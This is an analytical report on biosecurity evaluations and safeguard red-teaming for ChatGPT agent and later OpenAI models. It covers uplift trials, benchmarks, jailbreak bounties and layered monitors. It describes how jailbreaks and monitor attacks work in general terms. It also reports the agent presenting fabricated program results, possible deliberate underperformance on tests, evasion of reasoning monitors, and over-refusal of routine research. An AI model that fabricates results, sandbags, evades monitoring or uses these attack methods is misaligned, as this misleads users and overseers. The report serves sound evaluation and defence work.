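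FAR.AI's later work also suggests that bringing testers back is worthwhile. It got past all of GPT-5's real-time safeguards, according to its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025). OpenAI fixed the flaw before releasing GPT-5, three weeks after ChatGPT agent. FAR.AI may have succeeded because it knew the safeguards better by then, but it was also attacking a different product, and the newsletter doesn't give how many hours the testing took.

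Skilled testers can sometimes succeed quickly. UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak against GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, according to the news report *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. The institute had been attacking OpenAI's safeguards for about a year by then, so six hours may understate the work involved, and testers new to those safeguards might have found nothing in the same time.

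Public contests can produce far more attempts than a small contracted team could make by hand. Gray Swan (2025) ran one with UK AISI in March and April 2025, in which people made 1.8 million attempts to misuse AI agents in a month. But a company is unlikely to give a crowd of strangers a helpful-only model or its internal policy on bioweapons, so contests are less suited to tests that need either one.

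### Who pays

OpenAI does not say what it paid anyone who tested ChatGPT agent. Ahmad and colleagues recommend fair pay, informed consent and mental health support, because red teamers have to think like attackers and handle disturbing material, but the recommendations include no pay rates.

Under the general policy published in *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI charges commercial developers market rates where practical, since free testing would amount to a charitable subsidy for private companies. It limits income from these developers to 10 per cent of its annual revenue, so losing one client would hurt it less than it would hurt a company that depends on testing contracts. FAR.AI's funders include UK AISI, so two of the teams that tested ChatGPT agent had a financial link, though nothing suggests that it affected their findings.

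Unlike paid testing, prizes reward only success. Gray Swan's contest awarded $171,800, or about 10 cents per attempt and just under $3 for each of the 62,000 successful ones. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions in a biological and chemical challenge, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several jailbreaks. Researchers had to apply, and testing began on 29 July, 12 days after the product's release. Prizes are a cheap addition to paid testing, but they can't reliably replace it because an expert could spend weeks on such a challenge and earn nothing.

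A developer influences testing through money and also by choosing the release date, which sets the deadline for pre-release testing. A tester who asks for another month may not get it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, values outside assessors for their independent methods and specialist knowledge. But it says their work can't replace a company's internal safety processes, which leaves the final judgement with the company that wants to sell the product.

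### Who may publish

Developers have good reasons to keep some findings secret. If a jailbreak becomes public before the company has fixed it, any attacker can use it, and in biology the model's answer may itself be dangerous. Ahmad and colleagues add that testers with early access to a model could use it to get ahead in their own research or business.

Testers complain that secrecy often goes further than this. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) accept that researchers should stay quiet while a company repairs a flaw, but they object to non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) with no end date. Anthropic's bounty program on biological and similar weapons forbids participants to reveal even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent, and OpenAI's NDA covers every prompt, answer, finding and message. A researcher whose jailbreak works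 on several companies' models may not know whether an NDA with one company lets them warn the others. The companies also grade the severity of each report, often using rubrics the researcher can't see, and they have an obvious interest in a low grade.

Gleave runs FAR.AI, whose team tested ChatGPT agent, so he writes from experience but also has an interest in better terms for testers. He and Barton-Cooper say that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee to act on a report. They don't name the developers. Their sharpest criticism is of bounty programmes, and contracts for testing before a release may be different.

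Strict terms may also affect who volunteers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite online comments about a later OpenAI biology bounty, including one from a person who works on such problems and was reluctant to sign the NDA. The concern is plausible because independent researchers build their reputations by publishing, though a few comments are weak evidence of a wider boycott.

Anthropic's programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks in its Claude Fable 5 model shows that a developer can work with looser rules. It accepts reports from anyone, without an NDA, but doesn't pay researchers. They can warn other affected companies, and can publish after agreeing on the timing. Biology may need tighter limits, because dangerous instructions remain dangerous after the company has fixed the jailbreak that produced them. That justifies withholding the instructions, but not the fact that someone obtained them.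 Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar rule. NDAs would cover harmful answers and full prompts, and researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period.

FAR.AI already negotiates for some of this freedom. Its policy allows NDAs, which often prevent it from discussing tests of unreleased models, but rules out any agreement that would stop it from commenting freely on publicly available ones. It will delay publication to prevent harm, such as the exposure of an unpatched flaw, but not to protect a company from competition. It delayed publishing the details of its GPT-5 tests to prevent such harm. METR has more freedom under its newer agreement with Anthropic.

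Testers also need to keep their questions secret from the developer, which could otherwise train its next model to handle those questions without making it safer in general. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, according to three Google DeepMind employees, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The employees expect this secrecy to matter most for cybersecurity evaluations and tests by government bodies. The government testers of ChatGPT agent's biological safeguards got their queries from OpenAI, so the queries were not secret from the developer.

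*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal with 47 co-authors from the auditing organisation AVERI and elsewhere, argues that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food. An Illinois law of July 2026 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from 2028 and publish summaries of them. But the audits will check compliance, so the law may not give red teams any more hours with unreleased agents.

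## Measuring how much the agent helps with dangerous biology

To measure uplift directly, researchers have to give two groups of people the same task, let only one group use the AI, and compare the results. Such trials are slow and expensive, so evaluators rely mostly on tests without a control group. They ask specialists to question a helpful-only model and judge what it can do, or they give the model a fixed set of questions and compare its score with human experts' scores.

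Expert probing produces descriptions and ratings, and it can reveal abilities nobody thought to test for. A question set produces a score that evaluators can compare across models. Only a trial gives an estimate of uplift, with a margin of error. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, say their organisation shifted in 2025 from asking whether a model knows biology to asking whether it adds meaningfully to harmful capabilities. OpenAI used all three methods on ChatGPT agent that year, and the results gave noticeably different impressions of it.

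### What experts found in 2025

SecureBio gave the helpful-only agent ten questions from World-Class Biology (WCB), a test of expertise that few scientists have. SecureBio chose questions that o3 typically got wrong and that mainly required a thorough literature search, for example because the answer appeared in only one publication. ChatGPT agent got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

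Because SecureBio chose the questions this way, the result can't show that the agent was better at biology in general. The sample is also tiny. If o3 had a 15 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, it would get four or more right in about one in 20 attempts at the full set.

Still, the other results fit the idea that the agent's advantage came from combining sources. SecureBio also gave the agent 25 questions from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers practical laboratory problems. Like o3, it answered the ten control questions and failed the 15 hard ones. Browsing probably didn't help because much of this practical knowledge is never published.

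The agent's results on tasks with tools were uneven. It got a perfect score in nearly every run of a task that required writing code to design DNA fragments for a common laboratory technique. It partly succeeded at a task about evading controls on access to pathogens, and avoided an error that had tended to stop earlier models. But when SecureBio asked it to use a biological design program, it could not install or run it. Instead, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's results, as o3 had done after similar failures. A novice would probably believe the invented results and waste time on them.

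SecureBio's two virologists noticed that the agent gave more accurate citations and links than earlier models, which made obscure publications easier to reach. It could also handle background knowledge, experimental design and practical advice in a single request. A set of separate questions would not measure the benefit of combining these.

The seven experts invited by OpenAI rated the agent's success on the tasks they tried at an average of about 7.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. This average is not the share of tasks completed, and it combines ratings for two kinds of task. The experts thought the agent's answers to knowledge questions approached a specialist's, but they rated it lower on tasks that required tools, where it gave incomplete responses and had technical faults. With seven raters, one person giving a 3 instead of a 10 would lower the average by a full point, and OpenAI did not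 publish the individual ratings.

These experts expected graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields to benefit most, because they already have laboratory experience and can judge the advice. They thought the agent might reduce days of research to minutes, but that an inexperienced user would still need practical skills and critical judgement. OpenAI's High threshold does not cover the groups they expected to benefit most.

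Signature Science tested a harder task, designing new biological threats. Its experts found that the model could summarise published work effectively but gave no significant help beyond existing resources in designing a threat that was novel, feasible and dangerous. They rated none of the model's conversations as "Critical" risk. OpenAI does not say how many scenarios they tried, so it is hard to know what they might have found with a longer search.

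### Question sets and human baselines

A score of 45 per cent is hard to interpret without human scores on the same questions. OpenAI compared its models with several human baselines. A median baseline is the middle expert's score, and an 80th-percentile baseline is a score that only a fifth of experts beat. A consensus baseline is the score that the experts' most common answers would get.

Whether ChatGPT agent counted as "expert level" depended on the test and the baseline:

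- ProtocolQA Open-Ended has 108 questions about errors in published laboratory protocols. The agent scored higher than the other models but below the median of 19 scientists with doctorates, which was 42 per cent.
- On a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people usually learn by doing the work, every model beat the 80th-percentile expert score of 63 per cent. None beat the consensus score of 80 per cent.
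- On 350 virology questions from SecureBio, every model beat the human average of 40 per cent, but the agent did no better than earlier models.

OpenAI also had an older model grade the agent's long answers about five stages of creating a biological threat. The agent scored above 20 per cent on each stage, but OpenAI gives no human score for comparison, so these scores are hard to interpret.

Expert baselines can change even if the experts stay the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the flagship model released that September, uses 322 virology questions and gives credit only for selecting every true statement and no false ones. Under those rules, 36 virologists averaged 22.1 per cent. A model scored under the new rules would look much weaker than it is if compared with the old 40 per cent baseline. OpenAI also describes the same 54 per cent score on ProtocolQA as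 a consensus baseline in 2025 and an 80th-percentile baseline in 2026, without explaining the difference. Both models scored below 54 per cent, so the label did not affect the result.

### The novice quiz trial

The non-biologists OpenAI recruited each took two one-hour quizzes, one on abrin and one on anthrax, with 10 to 15 long-answer questions in each. They could use search engines and other resources but no language model for one quiz, and had ChatGPT agent for the other. Graders gave partial credit for specific and complete answers.

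| Quiz | Average without the agent | Average with the agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) | +5.8 points |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) | −0.9 points |

The ± figures are 95 per cent confidence intervals. OpenAI designed the trial to detect an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.6. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. OpenAI calls 0.6 a large effect, but by the usual rule of thumb 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

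OpenAI tested whether the effect was larger than 0.6 and got p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. It concluded that the agent did not have a large effect on people's ability to answer the questions. Failing to show that an effect is large does not show that it is small. However, testing whether the effect is smaller than 0.6 gives p-values of about 0.05 for abrin and 0.01 for anthrax. The anthrax results are therefore evidence against a large effect, while the abrin results are borderline at the conventional 0.05 threshold.

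OpenAI did not publish the effect sizes, but readers can estimate them from the table. The calculation for abrin goes as follows:

1. Dividing the half-width of each confidence interval by 1.96 gives the standard error, and multiplying that by the square root of the group size gives the standard deviation. This is about 13.5 points without the agent and 27.9 points with it.
2. Combining the two, weighted by group size, gives a standard deviation of about 22.7 points.
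3. The effect is therefore 5.8 ÷ 22.7, or about d = 0.26.
4. With groups of 38 and 48, the standard error of d is about 0.22, which gives a 95 per cent interval from roughly −0.17 to 0.68.

The abrin results are therefore compatible with a slight disadvantage, no effect or a moderate benefit. An effect of d = 0.5, well inside the interval, would put the average person with the agent ahead of about 69 per cent of people without it. The same calculation for anthrax gives d = −0.03, with an interval from about −0.48 to 0.41.

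A trial this small would usually miss a modest effect. If the true effect were 0.3, a standard test on groups of this size would detect it only about 28 per cent of the time. Raising that to 80 per cent would take roughly 175 people in each group.

Everyone took one quiz with the agent and one without, so the 48 people who had it for abrin were presumably the 48 who went without it for anthrax. One group may have been better at such quizzes, but averaging the two differences cancels out that advantage and leaves a gain of about 2.5 points from using the agent. OpenAI could have estimated the gain more precisely by comparing each person's two scores, but it published only group averages. It also doesn't explain why the other group shrank from 38 people to 33. If people left because the agent kept refusing them, for instance, their absence would distort the anthrax result.

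Participants used the pre-release product with its safeguards on, so the trial does not measure the model's raw ability. The small difference in scores could mean that the model could provide little beyond what a search engine finds, that the safeguards blocked the useful parts, or that novices didn't know what to ask. A trial with a helpful-only version would help separate these explanations.

OpenAI rightly reports the trial among its safeguard tests and calls it "not a perfect proxy for real world conditions". But two one-hour quizzes cannot support OpenAI's claim elsewhere that the trial demonstrated a low risk of users gathering dangerous information piece by piece over several sessions.

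### Testing novices in a laboratory

A good written answer does not guarantee a successful experiment. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues had 153 novices attempt laboratory work. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet.

The main endpoint was completing the laboratory workflow, which 5.2 per cent of the AI group and 6.6 per cent of the internet group did. If the groups were about equal in size, that is four people in the AI group and five in the internet group. The result gives no sign that AI made novices competent, but it is a poor test of smaller benefits because almost everyone failed. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate from 6 to 12 per cent, a trial of this size would have detected the change only about one time in four.

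Results for the individual tasks are more informative because more people succeeded at them. Hong and colleagues estimated that the AI group was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group's true success rate could therefore be anywhere from about a quarter lower than the other group's to more than two and a half times as high.

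This uncertainty grows when an attacker has to complete several tasks. If three independent tasks each became 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the chance of completing all three would rise by a factor of about 2.7. If the per-task factor were instead at the low or high end of the interval, the combined factor would be about 0.4 or 18. These figures are only illustrative, because real tasks are not independent and no success rate can exceed 100 per cent. They show that a modest benefit per task could matter, but this trial is too imprecise to establish whether it does.

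### Why the results disagree

Three results from 2025 can all be correct: AI models outscored the average virologist on a written test, the agent impressed seven experts, and novices with AI did only slightly better than novices without it.

A question set compares the model with experts, while both trials compared novices who had AI with novices who could search the internet. A model may answer a question better than most specialists and still provide no uplift if a novice could have found the same answer online.

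A benchmark gives the model a clear description of a problem, sometimes with a picture, whereas a novice in a laboratory first has to notice that something has gone wrong and work out which details matter. The invited experts could do this themselves, so their experience with the agent is a better guide to how much it would help a trained person than to how much it would help a beginner.

A model that gets 60 per cent of difficult questions right may top a benchmark, but one bad instruction can ruin an experiment. If a procedure has ten steps and the model's advice on each has a 90 per cent chance of being right, all ten will be right only about 35 per cent of the time. A persistent novice may recover from some errors by trying again, but neither a one-hour quiz nor a few hours of expert probing can show how often that happens. Laboratory work also requires manual skill, which a novice does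 not gain by reading advice.

It is better to treat high benchmark scores as a reason to run a trial than as a measure of danger. A trial that finds no effect is evidence only against effects it was large enough to detect, and only for the models and people it included.

### The models of 2026

Models have improved considerably since those trials, but the published evidence on newer models consists mostly of question sets and simulated tasks. OpenAI used four tests of practical laboratory knowledge to assess whether GPT-6 Astra could help novices. Because Astra refuses many questions about dangerous biology, OpenAI reports both its raw score and an adjusted score that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

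| Test | Questions | Expert threshold | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded the threshold on three of the four tests when refusals were counted as correct. The result on the tacit knowledge test depends entirely on this adjustment. The raw score is equivalent to 38 correct answers out of 60 and the adjusted score to 54, with the 16 additional answers being refusals or deliberately incomplete answers. SecureBio's method instead excludes refused questions, which would give 38 out of 44 here, or about 86 per cent. Neither method shows how the model would have answered the questions it refused.

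The thresholds are also less exact than they look. OpenAI set the one for TroubleshootingBench at the 80th percentile of 12 experts' scores, so it depends heavily on how two or three people scored. OpenAI thinks Astra may be near the limit of what this test and the tacit knowledge test can measure, and is considering retiring both. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026), which covers a model for life-science research, still includes TroubleshootingBench.

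SecureBio's external tests of Astra showed improvement in some areas but not others. Astra scored 57.8 per cent on VCT, the highest score SecureBio had seen. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT), it scored 65.9 per cent, about the same as OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On WCB, it scored 61.6 per cent, below Sol's 67.6 per cent.

Since ChatGPT agent, agents have improved most clearly at working with tools. In SecureBio's ReproBAIT benchmark, an agent must rebuild biological AI models from the papers that describe them. Astra's helpful-only version reached 83 per cent of the published performance, compared with 69 per cent for Sol on the same six tasks. The two versions of Astra were also the first models SecureBio tested that could generate designable proteins within the limits on time and computing power. In 2025, ChatGPT agent could not get a protein-design program to run and made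 up its results.

Advanced Screening Evasion tests whether an agent can get past the checks on DNA orders. Astra's helpful-only version scored 0.728, and Sol's scored 0.726. One response was the first to earn full credit on both parts of the scoring, but SecureBio's experts had doubts about its efficiency and reliability and were unsure it would work in practice.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra could help an expert develop a new threat, which would meet its higher "Critical" threshold. The four current tests ask the model to predict experimental results in virology and protein engineering, and Astra missed the threshold on all of them:

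- AAV Capsid Packaging Prediction: 0.528, against a threshold of 0.600.
- SHP2 Protein Function Prediction: 0.40, against 0.60.
- Coronavirus–ACE2 Cell-Entry Screen: 0.45 for the helpful-only version, against 0.75.
- Phage–plasmid Co-evolution: 12.58 for the helpful-only version, against 9.40, where lower is better.

OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary. It set them partly through internal discussion and expert advice, and for the last three it also surveyed 14 outside experts. On the SHP2 test, the helpful-only version scored 0.35, lower than the ordinary version, which suggests that refusals did not limit Astra's score.

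A low score can be misleading. In a test that OpenAI was retiring, Astra had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. It scored 0 per cent, when random guessing would score about 20 per cent. Astra lacked the information that each set contained only one correct answer, which some earlier versions had inferred from a label in the test files. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that proteins based on designs by the later GPT-6.2 showed signs of binding to five targets in laboratory tests. Specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose candidates, and designing a protein is a different task from picking one out of five. Even so, the laboratory results show that such models can be useful for designing binders, despite Astra's zero.

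OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. SecureBio reports in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that it received access on 26 October and delivered its final report 18 days later. The model scored about 61 per cent on VCT, nearly three times the expert baseline of 21.6 per cent. It improved slightly on HPCT but did worse than earlier models on WCB and on SecureBio's molecular biology test. The helpful-only version's score on Advanced Screening Evasion also fell, from 72.8 to 69.8 per cent. SecureBio saw no distinct step change in biological capability. Its VCT chart places Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 alongside GPT-6.2 Astra, so at least two developers have models that far outscore virologists on this test.

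OpenAI's own tests gave similar results. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that scores fell slightly on the tests for High capability and rose slightly overall on those for Critical capability. He worries that the model may be deliberately underperforming, since it showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. There is no direct evidence that this happened in the biological tests. But OpenAI had found that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform without being detected, so a low score is less reassuring than it would otherwise be.

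The new system card also addresses the question Signature Science examined in 2025. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get ideas for biological threats from a helpful-only version of the model. They found that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. The experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker without specialist knowledge, so their finding is weak evidence of what an expert with a promising idea could achieve.

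Turner also describes a test by Sequitur Research that addresses the gap between written advice and laboratory work. GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated, well-equipped laboratory, operating the instruments, recovering from mistakes and interpreting the data without further human guidance. The work would take several weeks in a real laboratory. If agents become able to run automated laboratories, a novice's lack of manual skill will matter less, and trials like the one by Hong and colleagues will no longer cover the most worrying case. OpenAI has not yet decided what score on this test would be concerning.

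## Testing the safeguards that should withhold that help

The biologists questioned a helpful-only model that OpenAI never released to the public. Anyone who wanted the same help from the released ChatGPT agent had to get past several layers of safeguards. OpenAI measured some of these layers separately, and outside testers attacked them together.

### What a request has to get past

The first layer is the model's training. OpenAI trained the agent to refuse all requests for help with weaponisation. It also trained the agent never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics, which can serve medicine as well as weapons, though the agent may still explain them in general terms.

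Two automated systems then check the conversation from outside the model. A fast classifier decides only whether text is about biology. If it is, a reasoning monitor, which is a second AI model, decides which of OpenAI's categories of biological content the text belongs to and whether the user may see it. This presumably saves computing power, because most of an agent's work, such as booking a restaurant, has nothing to do with biology.

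These checks cover all of the agent's traffic and run several times in each turn, on the user's message, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answer. Checking tool calls matters because an agent can do dangerous work without writing a dangerous answer, for instance by running code that saves its results to a file. OpenAI acknowledges that a user watching the agent work might briefly see forbidden information before the system blocks the final answer. It believes this information would rarely be detailed enough to cause harm, but it published no measurements to support this.

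The last layer focuses on users instead of individual messages. Automated systems and human reviewers, including experts on biological threats, look for users trying to create a weapon. OpenAI bans these users, tries to recognise them if they return under another account, and may report extreme cases to the police. A review may come after the agent has given a harmful answer. OpenAI accepts this because it expects an attacker to need weeks or months of help, which leaves time to intervene.

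### Why the rates cannot be multiplied

OpenAI published scores for the training and for both automated checks. In the table, recall is the share of relevant items that a check catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Safeguard | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Difficult prompts from red teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety | Safe answers to 87.9% |
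| Refusal training | High-risk and borderline prompts resembling real traffic | Safe answers to 96.9% |
| Topic classifier | Text resembling real traffic | Recall 96.0%, precision 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, and borderline cases | Recall 83.8%, precision 64.7% |

The training had improved since OpenAI's o4-mini, which the company did not class as highly capable in biology. The share of unsafe answers to the experts' prompts fell from 22.1 per cent with o4-mini to 12.1 per cent with the newer model.

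Combining these figures into one failure rate assumes that both safeguards' detection rates apply to the agent's unsafe answers. The agent answered 12.1 per cent of the experts' prompts unsafely. If the classifier flags 96.0 per cent of those answers for the monitor, and the monitor catches 83.8 per cent of the flagged answers, together they stop about 80 per cent of the total. Unsafe answers would then get through on about 2.4 per cent of the prompts, or roughly one in 42.

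This calculation mixes results from three kinds of material. Experts wrote the prompts behind the 12.1 per cent to defeat the agent. The classifier's score comes from text resembling everyday traffic, with machine-generated labels. The biology it missed might have been mostly harmless remarks about gardening, or might have included disguised requests. The monitor's test set was deliberately hard, so it may do better on ordinary dangerous requests than its score suggests.

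Multiplying the rates also assumes that the layers fail independently. Jailbreaks often disguise a request, and a disguise that gets past the model may also get past the monitor. If a quarter of the unsafe answers came from prompts that also got past both checks, at least about 3 per cent of all prompts would succeed. But the system scans each turn several times, so it may have more than one chance to catch a dangerous exchange. The true rate could therefore be above or below 2.4 per cent.

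Even a correct rate per prompt would be a poor measure of the risk from a persistent attacker. With a 2.4 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 91 per cent chance of getting at least one unsafe answer.

About 35 per cent of the monitor's alarms on the hard set were wrong, and such errors can obstruct legitimate users. OpenAI accepted false alarms in order to catch more dangerous content, and set the classifier to find at least 95 per cent of biological text. It planned a trusted access programme for researchers whose work the safeguards would obstruct. Vetted customers would get detailed answers on dual-use topics, but requests for weaponisation would remain blocked. The safety of the system would then depend partly on how well those customers protected their access.

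### From a conversation to a verdict

The Red Teaming Network's exercise tested the layers together, although the monitors were still early versions. For example, a tester might split a forbidden request across three conversations that each look harmless, with the agent using its browser and other tools throughout. If the tester decides that the answers would be dangerous in combination, they submit all three conversations with the chosen rubric.

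If the score is above OpenAI's internal threshold, the company either changes its product or moderation to stop the attack, or reviews the conversations by hand and concludes that its policy allows the content.

Testers considered 110 of the 179 submissions unsafe and flagged the other 69 for a second look, including 25 in which the agent seemed too cautious about harmless biology. Sixteen submissions scored above the threshold, and OpenAI says that before release it had either patched each one or judged it to be allowed. It does not say how many it patched, so there could have been anywhere from 0 to 16 real failures.

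At least 94 of the 110 submissions that testers considered unsafe did not exceed the threshold. The testers may have overestimated the danger, or the agent may have given harmful information that was missing from the rubric. OpenAI could help readers judge which explanation is right by publishing the reasons for the low scores, without the conversations. The 16 cases are 9 per cent of the 179 submissions, but this is not an attack success rate, because the total excludes attempts that the testers didn't submit.

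OpenAI acknowledges that experts disagree about which dual-use information to restrict, but says its policy errs on the side of caution. If so, it is also odd that an answer could exceed the company's risk threshold and still receive an "allowed" verdict.

### Universal jailbreaks

An attacker who follows the path in OpenAI's threat model needs answers to many questions. If each question requires its own jailbreak, the attacker has to keep experimenting, and every failed attempt may attract attention. A universal jailbreak removes most of that work because the attacker can reuse it. OpenAI therefore made preventing universal jailbreaks the main focus of its biological safeguards, and testers put more effort into finding them than into collecting individual harmful answers.

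UK AISI began searching for universal attacks on o3 with an earlier set of safeguards, but all seven of its attacks also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent before OpenAI patched them. The two models belong to the same family and had related safeguards, so it is unclear whether the attacks kept working because the models were similar or because the safeguards were. Either way, developers should try old jailbreaks on every new model.

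UK AISI found attacks on the monitors both by hand and with automated methods, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI then used a set of these attacks to measure and improve the monitors. The institute also found faults in the product's configuration that let malicious content enter or leave without triggering moderation. Even a monitor with perfect recall can't stop text it never receives, so such a fault would not show up in the table's scores. Testers can find it only by attacking the complete product.

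Depending on the flaw, OpenAI changed the product's engineering, corrected how it enforced its policies, or gave some classifiers extra training. According to OpenAI, UK AISI judged that the full system became substantially stronger during the collaboration. That judgement carries some weight because UK AISI had been breaking the system, though OpenAI, the company it was testing, is the one reporting it.

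In 40 hours of testing, FAR.AI found no attack that defeated every layer, but it found three partial vulnerabilities that each got past some of the defences. A partial vulnerability may be useless to an attacker by itself, but it leaves fewer layers to defeat. An attacker might also combine a method that gets past the refusal training with one that evades the monitor, if the two don't interfere with each other. OpenAI has not disclosed which layers the three attacks defeated.

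FAR.AI was more concerned about the safeguards' overall design, which relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use. An attacker who compromised that monitoring might defeat the whole system. FAR.AI still considered this approach more robust than checking only the final answer, because a monitor that reads the reasoning can take account of the model's goal. It concluded that ChatGPT agent seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

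Monitoring a model's reasoning may be less useful with newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information there. GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests, according to the system card passages quoted by thezvi. OpenAI's findings on GPT-6 Astra come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors, so they don't show that the biological monitor has become less effective. But a monitor that judges intent from the written reasoning will work less well if that reasoning reveals less.

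### Banning the testers

OpenAI also used the red-teaming to test its account reviews. It sent two days of the testers' traffic through its enforcement process, which combines automated and human review. The process put every tester active on those days in the queue for high-risk cases, and staff then reviewed and banned their accounts.

Account bans can offset the advantage an attacker gains from repeated attempts. If each failed attempt carried a hypothetical 2 per cent chance of leading to a ban, an attacker would have only about a 13 per cent chance of still having the account after 100 failures.

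The test was fairly easy. Red teamers who want the highest score on a rubric are likely to send many suspicious messages in a short time, while a patient attacker could hide a few dangerous questions among weeks of ordinary coursework. The test also can't measure how often the reviewers would ban an innocent biologist, because all the traffic came from red teamers. OpenAI did not publish the number of accounts or the time between the first suspicious message and the ban. That delay is especially important because OpenAI's defence depends on stopping attackers before they learn enough to cause harm.

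### Bounties after the launch

OpenAI accepted that someone might find a new universal jailbreak after the release, so it paid outsiders to keep looking. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) announced a ten-question challenge for ChatGPT agent, in which the winning prompt had to work from a new chat. Participants either came from a list of trusted biological red teamers or applied with their affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan. They needed an existing ChatGPT account and had to sign an NDA.

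OpenAI has changed the challenge several times since:

| Testing began or rules announced | Model | Challenge | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Ten questions | $25,000 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten questions, without triggering moderation | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in the Codex desktop app | Five questions, without triggering moderation | $25,000, later $50,000 |
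| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, with later models to follow | A predefined biosafety challenge | $50,000 |

OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) made the challenge harder by requiring a winning prompt to avoid setting off moderation checks as well as overcome the model's training. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) halved the number of questions but covered only Codex, the company's coding tool. A jailbreak found there might not work in ChatGPT, where the surrounding checks can differ.

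The number of questions greatly affects the difficulty. A jailbreak that worked on each question 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would get answers to all ten in a single run only about one time in nine, and to all five about one time in three. An attacker could ask again after a refusal, so a method that failed the ten-question challenge might still be dangerous. OpenAI partly allowed for this by offering smaller awards for partial success.

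In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a continuous private programme and doubled the reward. Its announcement does not include the results of the earlier rounds. The higher reward could mean that OpenAI had received too few useful reports, or that it now valued them more. NDAs make it difficult for participants to say publicly which explanation is right.

When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI's remediation team may reproduce it, confirm that the safeguards missed it and patch the automated systems. It may also update the policies and safety tests, and consider whether the model needs retraining. The team also looks for jailbreaks on social media and in the product's traffic, so it doesn't depend entirely on people who apply for a reward.

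### Safeguards in 2026

Standard tests now make it easier to compare developers' safeguards. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) introduced a set of benign, dual-use and high-risk biological prompts. A model does well if it refuses the dangerous prompts and answers the harmless ones. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says Sol refused 66 per cent of the high-risk prompts and correctly answered 99 per cent of the safe ones. The best models refused more than 90 per cent of the high-risk prompts by combining training with external checks, so Sol was unusually permissive for such a capable model.

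These scores can become outdated within months. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30 per cent while Marshall and colleagues were finishing their work. Google had started to block requests at the API, the interface through which other software uses the model. On this test, the model still answered benign prompts as readily as before.

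LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, got much less encouraging results when it tested models on disguised dangerous tasks and on routine research that resembles dangerous work. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports that the APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, the developer of Grok, all tended to refuse the routine tasks more often than the dangerous ones. This doesn't necessarily contradict the BioTIER results, because a safeguard that reacts to alarming words can do well when the two kinds of prompt look different but fail badly when an attacker hides the danger.

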